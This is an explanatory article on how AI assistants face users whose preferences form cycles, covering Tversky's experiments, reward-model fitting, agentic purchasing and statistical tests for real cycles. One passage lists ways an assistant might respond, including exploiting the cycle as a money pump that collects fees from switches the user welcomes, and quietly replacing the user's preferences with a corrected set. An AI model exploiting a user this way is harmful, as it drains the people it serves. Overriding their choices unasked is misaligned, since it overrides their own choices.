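# How an AI assistant should act when its user's preferences are intransitive

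## What it means for a user's preferences to be intransitive

A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Economists and decision theorists mostly assume this because it lets them rank a person's options from best to worst and act on the ranking. Some people have intransitive preferences that form a cycle. They prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and can give a sensible reason for each comparison on its own.

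If a user's preferences among three options form a cycle, then whichever option an AI assistant picks, the user would rather have had one of the other two. The instruction "do what the user prefers" works as long as the user prefers one option to all the others, but in a cycle there is no such option.

### Preference, strict preference and cycles

A user strictly prefers A to B when they would rather have A, and is indifferent between them when they find both equally good. A cycle is a chain of one user's strict preferences that leads back to its starting option, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Indifference among all the options is harmless, because any of them will do.

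Transitivity can also fail more mildly. A user may prefer A to B and B to C, yet be indifferent between A and C. A is still a safe choice, because the user prefers neither of the others to it. The hard case for an assistant is a cycle, in which the user prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A cycle needs at least three options, and three are enough to study, because if the user has a strict preference in every pair, any longer cycle contains three options that form a cycle themselves.

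People do not always answer the same question the same way, so a definition of preference has to allow for inconsistency. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky defines preference by choice frequency, the share of times a person picks a given option when offered the same pair repeatedly. The person prefers A to B if they pick A more than half the time. Transitivity then becomes a condition on frequencies called weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if a person picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they also pick A over C at least half the time. A user who picks A over B in 60 of 100 trials, B over C in 60 and A over C in 55 meets this condition. Their choices vary from trial to trial, but they still rank A first, B second and C third.

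Under this definition, a user's choices determine their preferences. A user may also have a considered view about which option is better, and that view can differ from what they choose day to day.

### Three flats

In this made-up example, a user wants to rent a flat. The task is a common one, and *How AI is changing the apartment search* (Swartz, 2026) describes tools that narrow a search to suit a renter's preferences. Flat X has a 20-minute commute and costs $1,800 a month, flat Y has a 28-minute commute and costs $1,650, and flat Z has a 36-minute commute and costs $1,500. The user cares most about the commute, so if two commutes differ by more than 10 minutes, the user picks the flat with the shorter one. Otherwise, the user picks the cheaper flat.

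| Pair | Difference in commute | Difference in rent | Deciding attribute | Preferred flat | Choice frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 8 minutes | $150 | rent | Y | 0.70 |
| Y and Z | 8 minutes | $150 | rent | Z | 0.80 |
| X and Z | 16 minutes | $300 | commute | X | 0.60 |

So the user prefers Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z. Journeys vary from day to day, so it is reasonable to ignore a difference of eight minutes. But two such differences add up to one large enough to matter to the user. In every pair, the shorter commute costs $18.75 a month for each minute saved. The user refuses to pay that rate to move from Z to Y or from Y to X, but pays it to move from Z straight to X.

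Tversky called such a rule a lexicographic semiorder. A person using it decides by the most important attribute when the difference is large enough, and otherwise by the next attribute. His example was an employer who values intelligence far above experience but knows that test scores are unreliable. When two candidates are within three IQ points of each other, the employer hires the more experienced one. With three suitably spaced candidates, the employer's preferences form a cycle, just as the renter's do. Tversky went on to produce cycles of this kind in the laboratory.

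A user who always applied the 10-minute rule would have choice frequencies of 1.00 throughout. The lower frequencies describe a user who mostly follows it, and they still violate weak stochastic transitivity. This user picks Y over X 70% of the time and Z over Y 80% of the time, so transitivity requires them to pick Z over X at least half the time. They do so only 40% of the time.

### Why no single score fits

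A scalar reward is a single number for each option, with the higher number on the option the user prefers. For a cycle of A over B, B over C and C over A, the numbers would have to satisfy

r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A),

and no number is greater than itself. How one arrives at the numbers makes no difference. A neural network that takes in floor plans, photographs and train timetables fails too, whatever its size, if its output is one score per flat. Where the options are finite in number and the user has an answer for every pair, the converse holds as well: transitivity is then all that a suitable scale requires, as Tversky notes.

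The impossibility has practical weight because the usual way of training language models on human feedback runs through such a score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the recipe. People compare pairs of responses, and developers then fit a reward model, which gives each response y a number r(y). The model ties the probability that someone prefers y to y′ to the difference between the two rewards. In the most common version, the Bradley–Terry model,

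P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the probability rises as y pulls ahead.

For the flats, a frequency of 0.70 for Y over X implies that Y's reward is higher than X's by ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85. By the same formula, Z's reward should be about 1.39 higher than Y's, and X's about 0.41 higher than Z's. These three steps lead from X back to X, so the differences should add up to zero, but they add up to about 2.6.

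Training on such data still produces a ranking. Halpern and colleagues give a theorem showing that, with unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the form of the reward, the fitted rewards rank the options by Borda score, which is how often an option wins against a randomly drawn rival. If each pair of flats comes up equally often, Z wins 60% of its comparisons, and X and Y win 45% each. The best-fitting rewards put X and Y level, with Z about 0.41 above them, and don't reveal that the data contained a cycle. They predict that the user will take Z over X 60% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. An assistant that relied on them would keep recommending Z to someone who usually chooses X over Z.

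Halpern and colleagues add that many developers keep only the majority choice for each pair, discarding the frequencies, before they fit a model. This makes the result worse for the flats, because each then has one win and one loss, and all three get the same reward, as if the user had no preference among them. General preference models, which score pairs of options instead of single ones, can represent the cycle.

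### Gaps, changes of mind and divided groups

A user can also have a gap in their preferences, where they prefer neither option but don't consider the two equally good. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying at home with his elderly mother, and found neither option better. A more everyday example from the paper is choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings.

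Philosophers use the small improvement test to distinguish a preference gap from indifference. If the price of the Lisbon trip drops slightly, a traveller who was indifferent between the two trips should now prefer Lisbon. If they still have no preference, they were not indifferent before. This inference assumes transitivity, so the test shows little about a user whose preferences cycle.

A scalar reward also can't represent preferences with gaps, because gaps violate a different axiom, completeness. Completeness requires that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equal, and Wang points out that a single reward function presupposes it. In practice, a user with a gap has no answer to give the assistant about that pair, whereas the renter has a ready answer about every pair, but the answers are inconsistent with each other.

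A change of mind can leave a record that looks like a cycle. Suppose a renter picks Y over X in March and Z over Y in April, then starts a job with longer hours and picks X over Z in June. They need not have held all three preferences at once. In April they may well have preferred Z to X, and since starting the job they may have ranked X first and Z last. Their assistant can use the June ranking and ignore the earlier choices. Tversky likewise distinguished systematic changes of taste, such as those due to learning, from the ordinary wavering that his definition allows for. By contrast, the user with the 10-minute rule could compare all three pairs in one afternoon and produce the cycle without changing their mind.

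A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when every member's preferences are consistent. Suppose three housemates are choosing between flats X, Y and Z. From best to worst, Ana ranks them Z, Y, X; Ben ranks them Y, X, Z; and Carla ranks them X, Z, Y. Ana and Ben prefer Y to X, Ben and Carla prefer X to Z, and Ana and Carla prefer Z to Y. Voting theorists call this majority cycle Condorcet's paradox.

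The two kinds of cycle are easy to confuse in the data that developers use for training, because the same figure can describe either one. In the notation of Halpern and colleagues, a preference of 0.70 means that 70% of annotators, the people who compare the responses, favour one response. For the renter, 0.70 means that one person picks Y in 70% of their own choices. Ana, Ben and Carla disagree with one another, so any way of settling the matter has to be fair to all three. The renter's cycle comes from one person's choices, so there is nobody else to be fair to or to outvote.

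### Assistants that act and buy

When software only recommended flats or flights, the person made the final choice, and a cycle in their preferences mostly concerned only them. That has been changing since autumn 2026. Meta announced its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent can fill out forms, negotiate and pay on a person's behalf, and can act on details that the person mentioned only once. For the renter, such a detail might be a passing remark that Z looks better than Y, which is only one of the three preferences in the cycle.

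OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, which it called "always-on agents" in *Introducing dots*. They can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. They required a $100 plan until 2 December, when OpenAI opened them to subscribers at $20 a month (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026).

For now, users must approve what their agents buy. Muse checks with the user before any purchase. Dots can pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November for some US subscribers. According to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects this requirement to loosen. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*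 (Steele, 2026), it anticipates users who "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits on spending, category or time period.

Neither safeguard deals with a cycle. A rent ceiling of $1,800 a month allows all three flats. Approval covers one purchase at a time, and the renter has a reason to approve Y in place of X, then Z in place of Y, then X in place of Z. If each switch carries a fee, the cycle is a money pump, a series of trades in which the person welcomes each trade but ends up where they began with less money.

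An assistant whose user has cyclic preferences could respond in four ways. It could give the user whichever option they pick in each comparison. It could profit from the cycle by offering a series of switches the user welcomes and collecting a fee for each, either for itself or for the company that runs it. It could show the user which choices conflict and let them decide whether to change some, all or none. Or it could correct the cycle by replacing the user's preferences with a transitive set close to them and acting on that.

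## How one person's choices come to form a cycle

The renter's cycle comes from one sensible rule, which is to ignore small differences in commute and choose by rent instead. Tversky tested whether real people's choices form cycles in this way. Earlier experiments had found no convincing cycles, and he suspected this was because the researchers had no theory for choosing which options to offer. So he designed options that would lead anyone using the rule to choose in a cycle.

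### Five gambles

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave a gamble's prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. The difference between $5.00 and $4.75 is easy to see, but discs that are 7/24 and 8/24 black look much the same. Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize, and between gambles far apart by the chance of winning. Such a person prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but also e to a.

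Tversky did not expect everyone to choose like this, so he first screened 18 Harvard undergraduates. They chose three times between each pair of neighbouring gambles and three times between a and e. Eight of them preferred the gamble with the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and also preferred e to a. Those eight returned for five weekly sessions and chose 20 times between each pair of the five gambles. Tversky mixed in other gambles to make earlier answers harder to remember, and the students were paid only the outcome of one gamble they had chosen.

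Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity. By Tversky's test, the violations were statistically significant at the 0.05 level for five of them, although later researchers disputed how many of these cycles were real. The violations all ran in the direction he had predicted, whereas random errors should have gone both ways. One student chose the gamble with the higher prize 75% to 85% of the time when the two gambles were neighbours, 60% to 70% when they were two steps apart, 40% to 45% when they were three steps apart, and only 15% when they were a and e.

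Tversky had picked these students as likely to cycle, so six out of eight doesn't show how common cycles are. The spacing of the gambles also mattered. He ran the screening test on 36 other students with three versions of the gambles. Thirteen met the criterion on the original set, 6 when he doubled the steps in the chance of winning, which made them harder to overlook, and 8 when he instead cut the steps in the prize from 25 cents to 10, which left less reason to overlook the chances. These counts may include some students without a cycle, since the criterion allowed one exception among the neighbouring pairs, and answers with an exception fit a ranking. Still, the counts suggest that the same person could cycle over one set of flats and rank another.

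### College applicants

Tversky's second experiment used a task closer to everyday decisions. He asked 36 undergraduates which of two applicants they would admit to college, given each applicant's percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. The applicants who ranked higher on ability ranked lower on the other two traits. He told the students that ability would matter most, but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable.

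Fifteen students choosing between applicants mostly ignored small differences in ability and mostly decided by large ones. From their answers, Tversky estimated how large a difference in ability had to be before each student acted on it. He then made up five new applicants for each student. Applicants next to each other in ability differed by less than that student's threshold, while the strongest and weakest differed by more. About two weeks later, the students chose between each pair of their new applicants three times.

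About 31% of the triples of applicants were intransitive. Chance variation would have produced about 20% if the students' underlying preferences had been transitive. The threshold rule predicted 30%. With only three choices per pair, the evidence about any single student is weak, but the excess over 20% across all students was statistically significant.

None of the 15 realised that their preferences were intransitive. A few denied it emphatically and asked to see the record. One student, shown the conflicting choices, said they were a mistake, but called the threshold rule "a reasonable way to make choices" when Tversky explained it. A participant in the gambling experiment described the rule almost exactly as Tversky had written it. When asked whether it could lead to intransitive choices, the participant replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

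Part of Tversky's explanation was that people usually decide in sequence. A renter who has picked Y over X and then Z over Y is more or less committed to Z. They may never compare Z with X, which somebody else may have rented by then. So an assistant can't count on its user to report a cycle.

### Ignoring small differences or weighing them all

The threshold rule is called a lexicographic semiorder. "Lexicographic" means that attributes are compared in order of importance, much as words in a dictionary are ordered by their first letter, then their second. A semiorder is an ordering in which differences up to some threshold don't count. The commutes differ by 8 minutes between X and Y and between Y and Z, and by 16 between X and Z. The renter's threshold of 10 minutes therefore produces a cycle, as would any threshold from 8 up to but not including 16. If the threshold were below 8, the renter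 would always choose by commute and rank the flats X, Y, Z. If it were 16 or more, the renter would always choose by rent and rank them Z, Y, X.

A person can also cycle without ignoring anything. In Tversky's additive difference model, the person compares two options on each attribute in turn, decides how much each difference matters, and adds up the results. They prefer x to y when

φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)) > 0.

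Here uᵢ(x) is how good option x is on attribute i, and the function φᵢ turns a difference on that attribute into a weight. Larger differences always get more weight, and a disadvantage counts as much against an option as an equal advantage does for it.

Suppose the renter counts each dollar of rent at face value, but treats a commute shorter by m minutes as worth 1.5m² dollars a month. Eight minutes are then worth $96, less than the $150 difference in rent, so the renter picks Y over X and Z over Y. Sixteen minutes are worth $384, more than the $300 difference in rent, so the renter picks X over Z. This is the same cycle as before, even though the renter now gives every minute some weight.

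If the renter had valued each minute at a fixed rate, there would have been no cycle. Below $18.75 a minute the cheaper flat wins every comparison, and above it the shorter commute does. Tversky proved how far this generalises:

- With one attribute, preferences in the additive difference model are always transitive.
- With two, they are transitive only if both weighting functions have the same shape, so that φ₁(δ) = φ₂(tδ) for some positive number t.
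- With three or more, they are transitive only if every weighting function is a straight line.

The two-attribute condition holds if the renter squares differences in rent as well. Going from neighbouring flats to X and Z doubles both differences, which quadruples both weights, so the same attribute still outweighs the other. The original renter fails the condition because one function is curved and the other is linear.

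With a third attribute, squaring every difference no longer prevents a cycle. Suppose flat P beats flat Q by 3 units on the first attribute and loses by 2 on each of the others. The squared wins minus the squared losses come to 9 − 4 − 4 = 1, so the user prefers P to Q. Q beats flat R by 3 on the second attribute and loses by 2 on each of the others, so the total is again 1 and the user prefers Q to R. But P beats R by only 1 on each of the first two attributes and loses by 4 on the third. The total is 1 + 1 − 16 = −14, so the user prefers R to P.

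The lexicographic semiorder is an extreme case of the same model, in which the weight of a difference stays at zero up to the threshold and then jumps. Most people who cycle seem to be less abrupt. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed Tversky's gambling data together with four repetitions of the experiment. They compared a threshold model with a simple additive difference model, in which the pull of the higher prize changes steadily as the gambles get further apart. A model with a cycle best described 34 of the 90 people whose choices they could analyse. The additive model fitted better for 23 of these 34 and the threshold model for 2, while the test could not separate the two for the other 9. If people choose flats the way they choose gambles, a renter is more likely to give the commute steadily more weight as the gap widens than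 to start caring about it at exactly 10 minutes.

### Regret

When outcomes are uncertain, people can also compare options by what they might miss. In regret theory, a person choosing between two gambles imagines each way things could turn out and compares what they would get with what the other gamble would have given them. They prefer x to y when

p₁Q(u(x₁) − u(y₁)) + … + pₙQ(u(xₙ) − u(yₙ)) > 0,

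where pⱼ is the probability of event j, u(xⱼ) is how much they value what x pays in that event, and Q gives the weight of the gap. This has the same form as the additive difference model, with events in place of attributes. If large gaps weigh more than in proportion to their size, preferences can cycle.

In *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015) built sets of gambles like the one below. The three events are equally likely, and the numbers show how much the person values each prize.

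| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Each row adds up to 10, so someone who weighs gaps in proportion to their size is indifferent among the three. Gamble A is ahead of B by 2 in the first event and behind by 1 in each of the others. If one gap of 2 outweighs two gaps of 1, the person prefers A to B. Likewise, the person prefers B to C because of the second event, and C to A because of the third.

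Baillon and colleagues then tested whether people choose by regret. They measured how each of 54 students in Rotterdam valued money and weighed gaps between outcomes, dropped four whose answers looked confused, and gave the rest gambles tailored to their own measurements. Large gaps weighed more than in proportion for 35 of the remaining 50. Yet only 6% to 20% of the students made choices that formed a cycle, depending on the set of gambles. In simulations of people who choose by regret, the share was always above 25%, and about half in the more realistic cases. Regret theory explains how a cycle could arise, but in this experiment it predicted poorly who would have one.

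### When "more likely to pay more" goes in a circle

Some goals produce a cycle by arithmetic alone. In 1959, Steinhaus and Trybula described sets of three independent random quantities in which the first is likely to exceed the second, the second is likely to exceed the third, and the third is likely to exceed the first. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, give an example with three investment portfolios, whose returns are independent of each other:

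- A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million with probability 1/3.
- B pays $3 million for certain.
- C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million with probability 2/3.

A pays more than B whenever A pays $4 million, which has probability 2/3. B pays more than C whenever C pays $2 million, which also has probability 2/3. C pays more than A if C pays $5 million (probability 1/3), or if C pays $2 million and A pays $1 million (2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9), for a total probability of 5/9. A broker who earns a bonus for picking the better performer of two portfolios should therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. All three portfolios have an average payoff of $3 million, so someone who cared only about the average would be indifferent among them.

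This rule is another extreme case of weighing differences, because winning by $1 million counts as much as winning by $3 million. Among three such portfolios, the smallest winning probability can be no higher than (√5 − 1)/2, or about 62%.

Butler and Pogrebna used the paradox to design ten sets of three lotteries, and added an eleventh set of a more familiar kind as a control. They tested these on 100 students at the University of Warwick. The students chose between each pair of lotteries in a set, and later faced the same choices again. Each student was paid according to one of their choices, drawn at random. On average, 26.5% of the response patterns in the ten sets were cycles, compared with 6% in the control set.

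The highest rate was 59%, in a set where each lottery had three equally likely prizes. Lottery X paid £15, £15 or £3, lottery Y always paid £10, and lottery Z paid £27, £5 or £5. Someone who chose whichever lottery was more likely to pay more would pick X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Most of the students who cycled made the opposite choices, picking Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z. This direction was also the more common one across the ten sets as a whole.

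In *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, Birnbaum (2020) used how often students changed their answers the second time to estimate how many of these cycles were slips. He found convincing evidence of real cycles in three of the eleven sets, all in this opposite direction. In the set with the £27 prize, he estimated that about half the students had a real cycle, though his model fitted that set poorly. He also showed that regret theory can produce cycles in this direction. Very few students, if any, seem to have been choosing the option more likely to win, so the recipe produced cycles for a different reason than the one that inspired it.

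### Requests that invite a cycle

In each of these cases, the person compares two options feature by feature and weights differences out of proportion to their size. The values they give to two small differences then don't add up to the value they give to the combined difference. The renter values 8 minutes at $96 but 16 minutes at $384, though twice $96 is only $192.

These experiments did not involve AI assistants, but the results suggest that an assistant should look out for certain requests, including requests to compare flats, phones or job candidates that differ only slightly and trade one attribute against another. Tversky argued that people are more likely to judge each option as a whole when they see options one at a time, and more likely to compare differences when they see one attribute at a time. If he was right, an assistant that compares flats by going through the commutes and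 then the rents is more likely to cause a cycle than one that describes each flat in turn.

Add-ons can also lead to a cycle. In Tversky's example, a car buyer intends to buy the simplest model, at $2,089. Power steering brings the price to $2,167, a radio adds $47, and power brakes add $64, and each increase seems negligible. The buyer ends up with a fully equipped car at $2,593, and may then prefer the simplest model after all, because the extras together are not worth $504. An assistant that books a trip and offers a better seat, then an extra bag, then a later checkout could lead its user into the same kind of cycle.

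A cycle can also form when a user asks which of two options is more likely to do better. Suppose a commuter has three routes to work, with independent delays. The first takes 15 minutes on two days out of three and 30 minutes on the third. The second always takes 20 minutes. The third takes 10 minutes on one day out of three and 25 minutes on the other two. The first route is more likely to be faster than the second, the second is more likely to be faster than the third, and the third is more likely to be faster than the first, with the same probabilities as for the portfolios. An assistant could correctly say which route in each pair will probably be quicker, and its answers would still form a cycle. If the commuter asks for the shortest average time instead, all three routes tie at 20 minutes.

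## Telling a real cycle from noise and changing circumstances

An assistant has to work out what its user prefers from a record of what the user chose. If the record contains a cycle, the user's preferences may really be cyclic. But the user may instead have an ordinary ranking and sometimes pick the wrong option by accident, or have a ranking that depends on circumstances missing from the record. An assistant that mistakes either of these for a real cycle will conclude that no option suits the user best, when one does.

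### The adviser who changes buildings

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe Jim, a doctoral student who meets his adviser three times a week. Each time, he lets her choose between two of three meeting places on campus. Over 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. Tversky defined preferring an option as picking it more than half the time. By that definition her preferences form a cycle, and Jim starts to doubt her rationality.

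Her explanation is that she always picks the place nearest to where she teaches that day, and she teaches in three different buildings.

| Day | Nearest | Next | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | alumni centre | library | coffee shop |
| Wednesday | library | coffee shop | alumni centre |
| Friday | coffee shop | alumni centre | library |

On Mondays the alumni centre is nearest, then the library, then the coffee shop. On Wednesdays the order is library, coffee shop, alumni centre, and on Fridays it is coffee shop, alumni centre, library. Her ranking is consistent on any one day, but the three rankings combine by majority into a cycle, as those of the three housemates, Ana, Ben and Carla, do. An assistant with her timetable could book the right place every time.

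### The triangle inequality

Regenwetter and his co-authors use a mixture model to describe someone like the adviser. On each occasion the person chooses by one ranking of the options, and each possible ranking has some probability of being the one used. The ranking can differ from one occasion to the next, but it is always transitive.

Such a person's choice frequencies have a limit. Take the comparisons A over B, B over C, and C over A. No ranking agrees with all three, because that would be a cycle, so every ranking agrees with at most two. The frequency with which the person picks A over B is the total probability of the rankings that place A above B, and the same goes for the other pairs. Adding up the three frequencies therefore counts each ranking at most twice. Since the probabilities of the rankings add up to 1,

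P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

This is the triangle inequality. For up to five options it is also sufficient, so if it holds around every cycle of three, some mixture of rankings fits the frequencies.

The adviser's frequencies add up to exactly 2, the most that a mixture allows. Jim considers switching to his friend Bob's adviser, who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. Those choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but no timetable could explain them. Bob's adviser picks C over A 30% of the time, so his frequencies add up to 2.1 (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3). If he chose by distance, he would have to pick A over C at least 80% of the time.

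The renter's choice frequencies for the three flats also add up to 0.70 + 0.80 + 0.60 = 2.1. If those are the true frequencies, the renter can't simply be switching between rankings. The sum is 3 on any occasion when the renter has the cycle and at most 2 on any other, so an average of 2.1 means the renter has the cycle at least a tenth of the time.

That conclusion doesn't account for slips, which can also take the sum above 2. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) gives the example of a person who always prefers x to y and y to z, but picks the wrong option 5% of the time in those two pairs and 25% of the time between x and z. The sum is 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.25 = 2.15. Bob's adviser could likewise have one fixed ranking and often slip.

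The renter could not. Someone with a fixed ranking who slips less than half the time still picks the better-liked option most of the time in every pair, so their majority choices follow the ranking. The renter's majority choices form a cycle. Nor would it help to suppose that the renter both slips and switches between rankings. If the slip rate e in a pair is the same whichever ranking the renter has at the time, a frequency of p without slips becomes

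p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e,

which is on the same side of one half as p, and closer to it. When all three frequencies are above one half, slips can only have lowered the sum. So three frequencies above one half that add up to more than 2 are good evidence of a real cycle, as long as there are enough choices behind them.

### How often people exceed the limit

Six of Tversky's eight students exceeded the limit somewhere among the five gambles. Regenwetter and colleagues found that only one did so by a statistically significant margin, and a second was borderline. They also examined 107 data sets that pooled many people's answers. Twelve exceeded the limit, four of them significantly, which is about what chance would produce.

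They then repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 students not screened for cycles. The students chose 20 times between each pair of gambles in three sets, two with cash prizes and one with prizes such as film rentals and paperbacks. Only one student exceeded the limit significantly, in both cash sets but not in the third. Regenwetter and colleagues concluded from Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies that there is little evidence of intransitive preferences.

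The number of cycles in someone's answers turned out to be a poor guide to whether their preferences are really cyclic. In one set, the student with the significant result gave answers containing 29 cyclic triples. Twelve other records contained more, yet six of those fitted a mixture of rankings perfectly.

These results don't rule out mild cycles. The team estimated that 20 choices per pair would expose a violation about 77% of the time, on average across violations of every size. But for frequencies like the renter's, a simple binomial test on 20 choices per pair would be significant only about one time in ten.

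Tversky's test of weak stochastic transitivity contained an error. Tversky had reported violations in five of the eight students, but when Iverson and Falmagne corrected the test in 1985, they found a significant violation in only one. Ranyard and colleagues, using more accurate methods, found violations in three.

### Asking twice

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum and his colleagues measure slips directly. In their true-and-error model, each person's preferences, cyclic or not, stay the same throughout a session, and the person picks the wrong option in a given pair with probability e. The researchers ask people about each pair twice, with other questions in between. A person's answer changes only if they slip exactly once, which has probability 2e(1 − e). If 32% of people change their answer, e is 0.2.

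A real cycle should reappear when the researchers repeat the questions, but an accidental one usually should not. Suppose e is 0.1 for every pair. Someone who ranks the flats Z, Y, X will show the renter's cycle if they slip only when comparing X with Z. This happens about 8% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9), and twice in a row less than 1% of the time. Someone who really has the cycle will show it twice in a row 53% of the time.

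Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, tested hundreds of people with Tversky's gambles. In one version, 417 students read the chances of winning as numbers. For gambles a, c and e, five students repeated the cycle Tversky had predicted and five repeated its reverse, while 220 twice ranked the gambles by the chance of winning. Using their model, Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated that about 5% had a real cycle, compared with 1% of the 327 students who saw prizes a hundred times larger.

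When Birnbaum and Gutierrez used pie charts without numbers, as Tversky had, the estimate was about 6%, compared with 1% to 2% for charts with numbers. They suspect most of these cycles came from an illusion in which two similar slices look equal.

Other gambles gave similar results. In *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009) used sets of gambles for which two theories of choice predicted cycles. One set was a 50% chance of $100, a 90% chance of $50, and $37 for certain. They estimated that fewer than 2% of people had a cycle in that set, and they could not rule out that nobody did. If three people had repeated the predicted cycle, that would have been enough to rule it out.

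Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Risky Decision Making*, tried to provoke cycles in another way. Many people will choose a clearly inferior gamble if a complicated description hides this. Someone who notices the inferior gamble in two simple comparisons but misses it in a third will choose in a cycle. Very few participants, if any, really had cyclic preferences.

The method can detect real cycles. From responses to the pie charts without numbers, Birnbaum and Gutierrez could conclude that not everyone's preferences were transitive.

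Birnbaum also objects to the way researchers test the triangle inequality. The usual tests treat each choice as an independent draw, but his participants picked inferior gambles less and less often as the experiment went on. The sum can also miss real cycles. Someone who has a cycle on half of all days and the reverse cycle on the rest will pick each option in a pair half the time, for a sum of 1.5, which satisfies the inequality.

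### Timing the choices

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani also look at how long each choice takes. People generally decide faster, and make fewer mistakes, when they like one option much more than the other, so a slow choice is more likely to be a mistake.

Let G(x, t) be the share of all choices between x and y in which the user picks x and takes no longer than t, and let G(y, t) be the same for y. The choices reveal a preference for x if

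G(x, t) ≥ G(y, t) at every time t,

and the preference is strict if the left side is larger for some t. In other words, whatever deadline one sets, the user must have picked x at least as often as y among the choices made by then.

We can see why this works by treating the user's leaning at the moment of choice as a number. It is positive when they pick x, negative when they pick y, and further from zero the faster they decide. If strong leanings towards x are at least as common as equally strong leanings towards y, at every strength, then the average leaning can't be negative. The model assumes that noise averages out to zero, so the average leaning is the user's underlying preference, whatever other properties the noise has.

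The condition screens out changing circumstances, as the adviser's case shows. She picks the alumni centre over the library on two days out of three. But on Wednesdays she is next to the library, and the alumni centre is the farthest of the three places. If she decides faster when the difference in distance is larger, her quickest choices between the two favour the library. The condition then fails for the alumni centre at short deadlines, so her apparent cycle does not count as real.

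Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the condition to two existing data sets. In one, 30 people in a brain scanner chose among five gambles much like Tversky's, with prizes from $400 to $500, and faced each pair 20 times. The majority choices of subjects 26 and 27 each contained a cycle.

| | Subject 26 | Subject 27 |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | $500 over $475: 55% | $400 over $425: 65% |
| Second pair | $475 over $450: 80% | $425 over $450: 90% |
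| Third pair | $450 over $500: 60% | $450 over $400: 60% |
| Sum of frequencies | 1.95 | 2.15 |
| Pairs that meet the condition | first and second | all three |

Subject 26's choices in the third pair fail the condition, so this subject may have a consistent ranking, with the $500 gamble first and the $450 gamble last. Subject 27's choices meet the condition in every pair, so by this method the cycle is real. The frequencies alone could not have shown whether the cycle was real, because with 20 choices per pair a sum of 2.15 could easily be chance.

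The other data set came from 60 people, who made 960 choices each. For each person in both data sets, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues kept only the loops of gambles (sequences that return to their starting point) in which every pair met the condition in one direction or the other. They then calculated what share of these revealed loops were intransitive. The median share was 19.69% among the 60 people and 9.09% among the 30. Everyone in the larger group had some intransitive loops. The researchers call this conclusive evidence that some preferences are not transitive.

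### Weighing the disagreement

The median of 19.69% is a share of one person's loops, not the share of people who have cyclic preferences. A single odd preference can appear in many loops. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of a ranking of 102 items, where reversing only the preference between the first and last creates 100 cycles.

The response-time condition also applies to true choice frequencies and response times, which 20 choices can only estimate. Subject 27 picked the $450 gamble over the $400 one 12 times out of 20. Someone choosing at random would have about a one in four chance of picking it at least that often. The cycle depends on this preference, which could be due to chance.

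Ranyard and colleagues provide better evidence that some individuals have stable cycles. In their Bayesian analysis of five experiments with Tversky's gambles, a model that breaks the triangle inequality had strong support for 27 of the 90 people with usable data. If we exclude 13 people whom the original researchers had screened for cycles, the count is 20 of 77, or about a quarter. In Regenwetter's experiment, the model had strong support for only one of 18 people.

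They also used people's choices in one set of trials to predict who would violate weak stochastic transitivity in another. Of the 29 people they expected to violate it, 20 did, compared with 5 of the other 31. Random slips would not carry over like this. A steady mixture of rankings could, but it is hard to think of anything in a laboratory that would have the same effect as the adviser's timetable.

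A minority of people therefore seem to have real cycles. For Tversky's gambles, the estimates run from about 1% with the true-and-error model to about 25% with the Bayesian comparison. Tversky designed those gambles to provoke cycles, and most of the other experiments used options chosen for the same purpose. The rate is probably lower for an ordinary shortlist of flats or phones, though none of these studies measured it.

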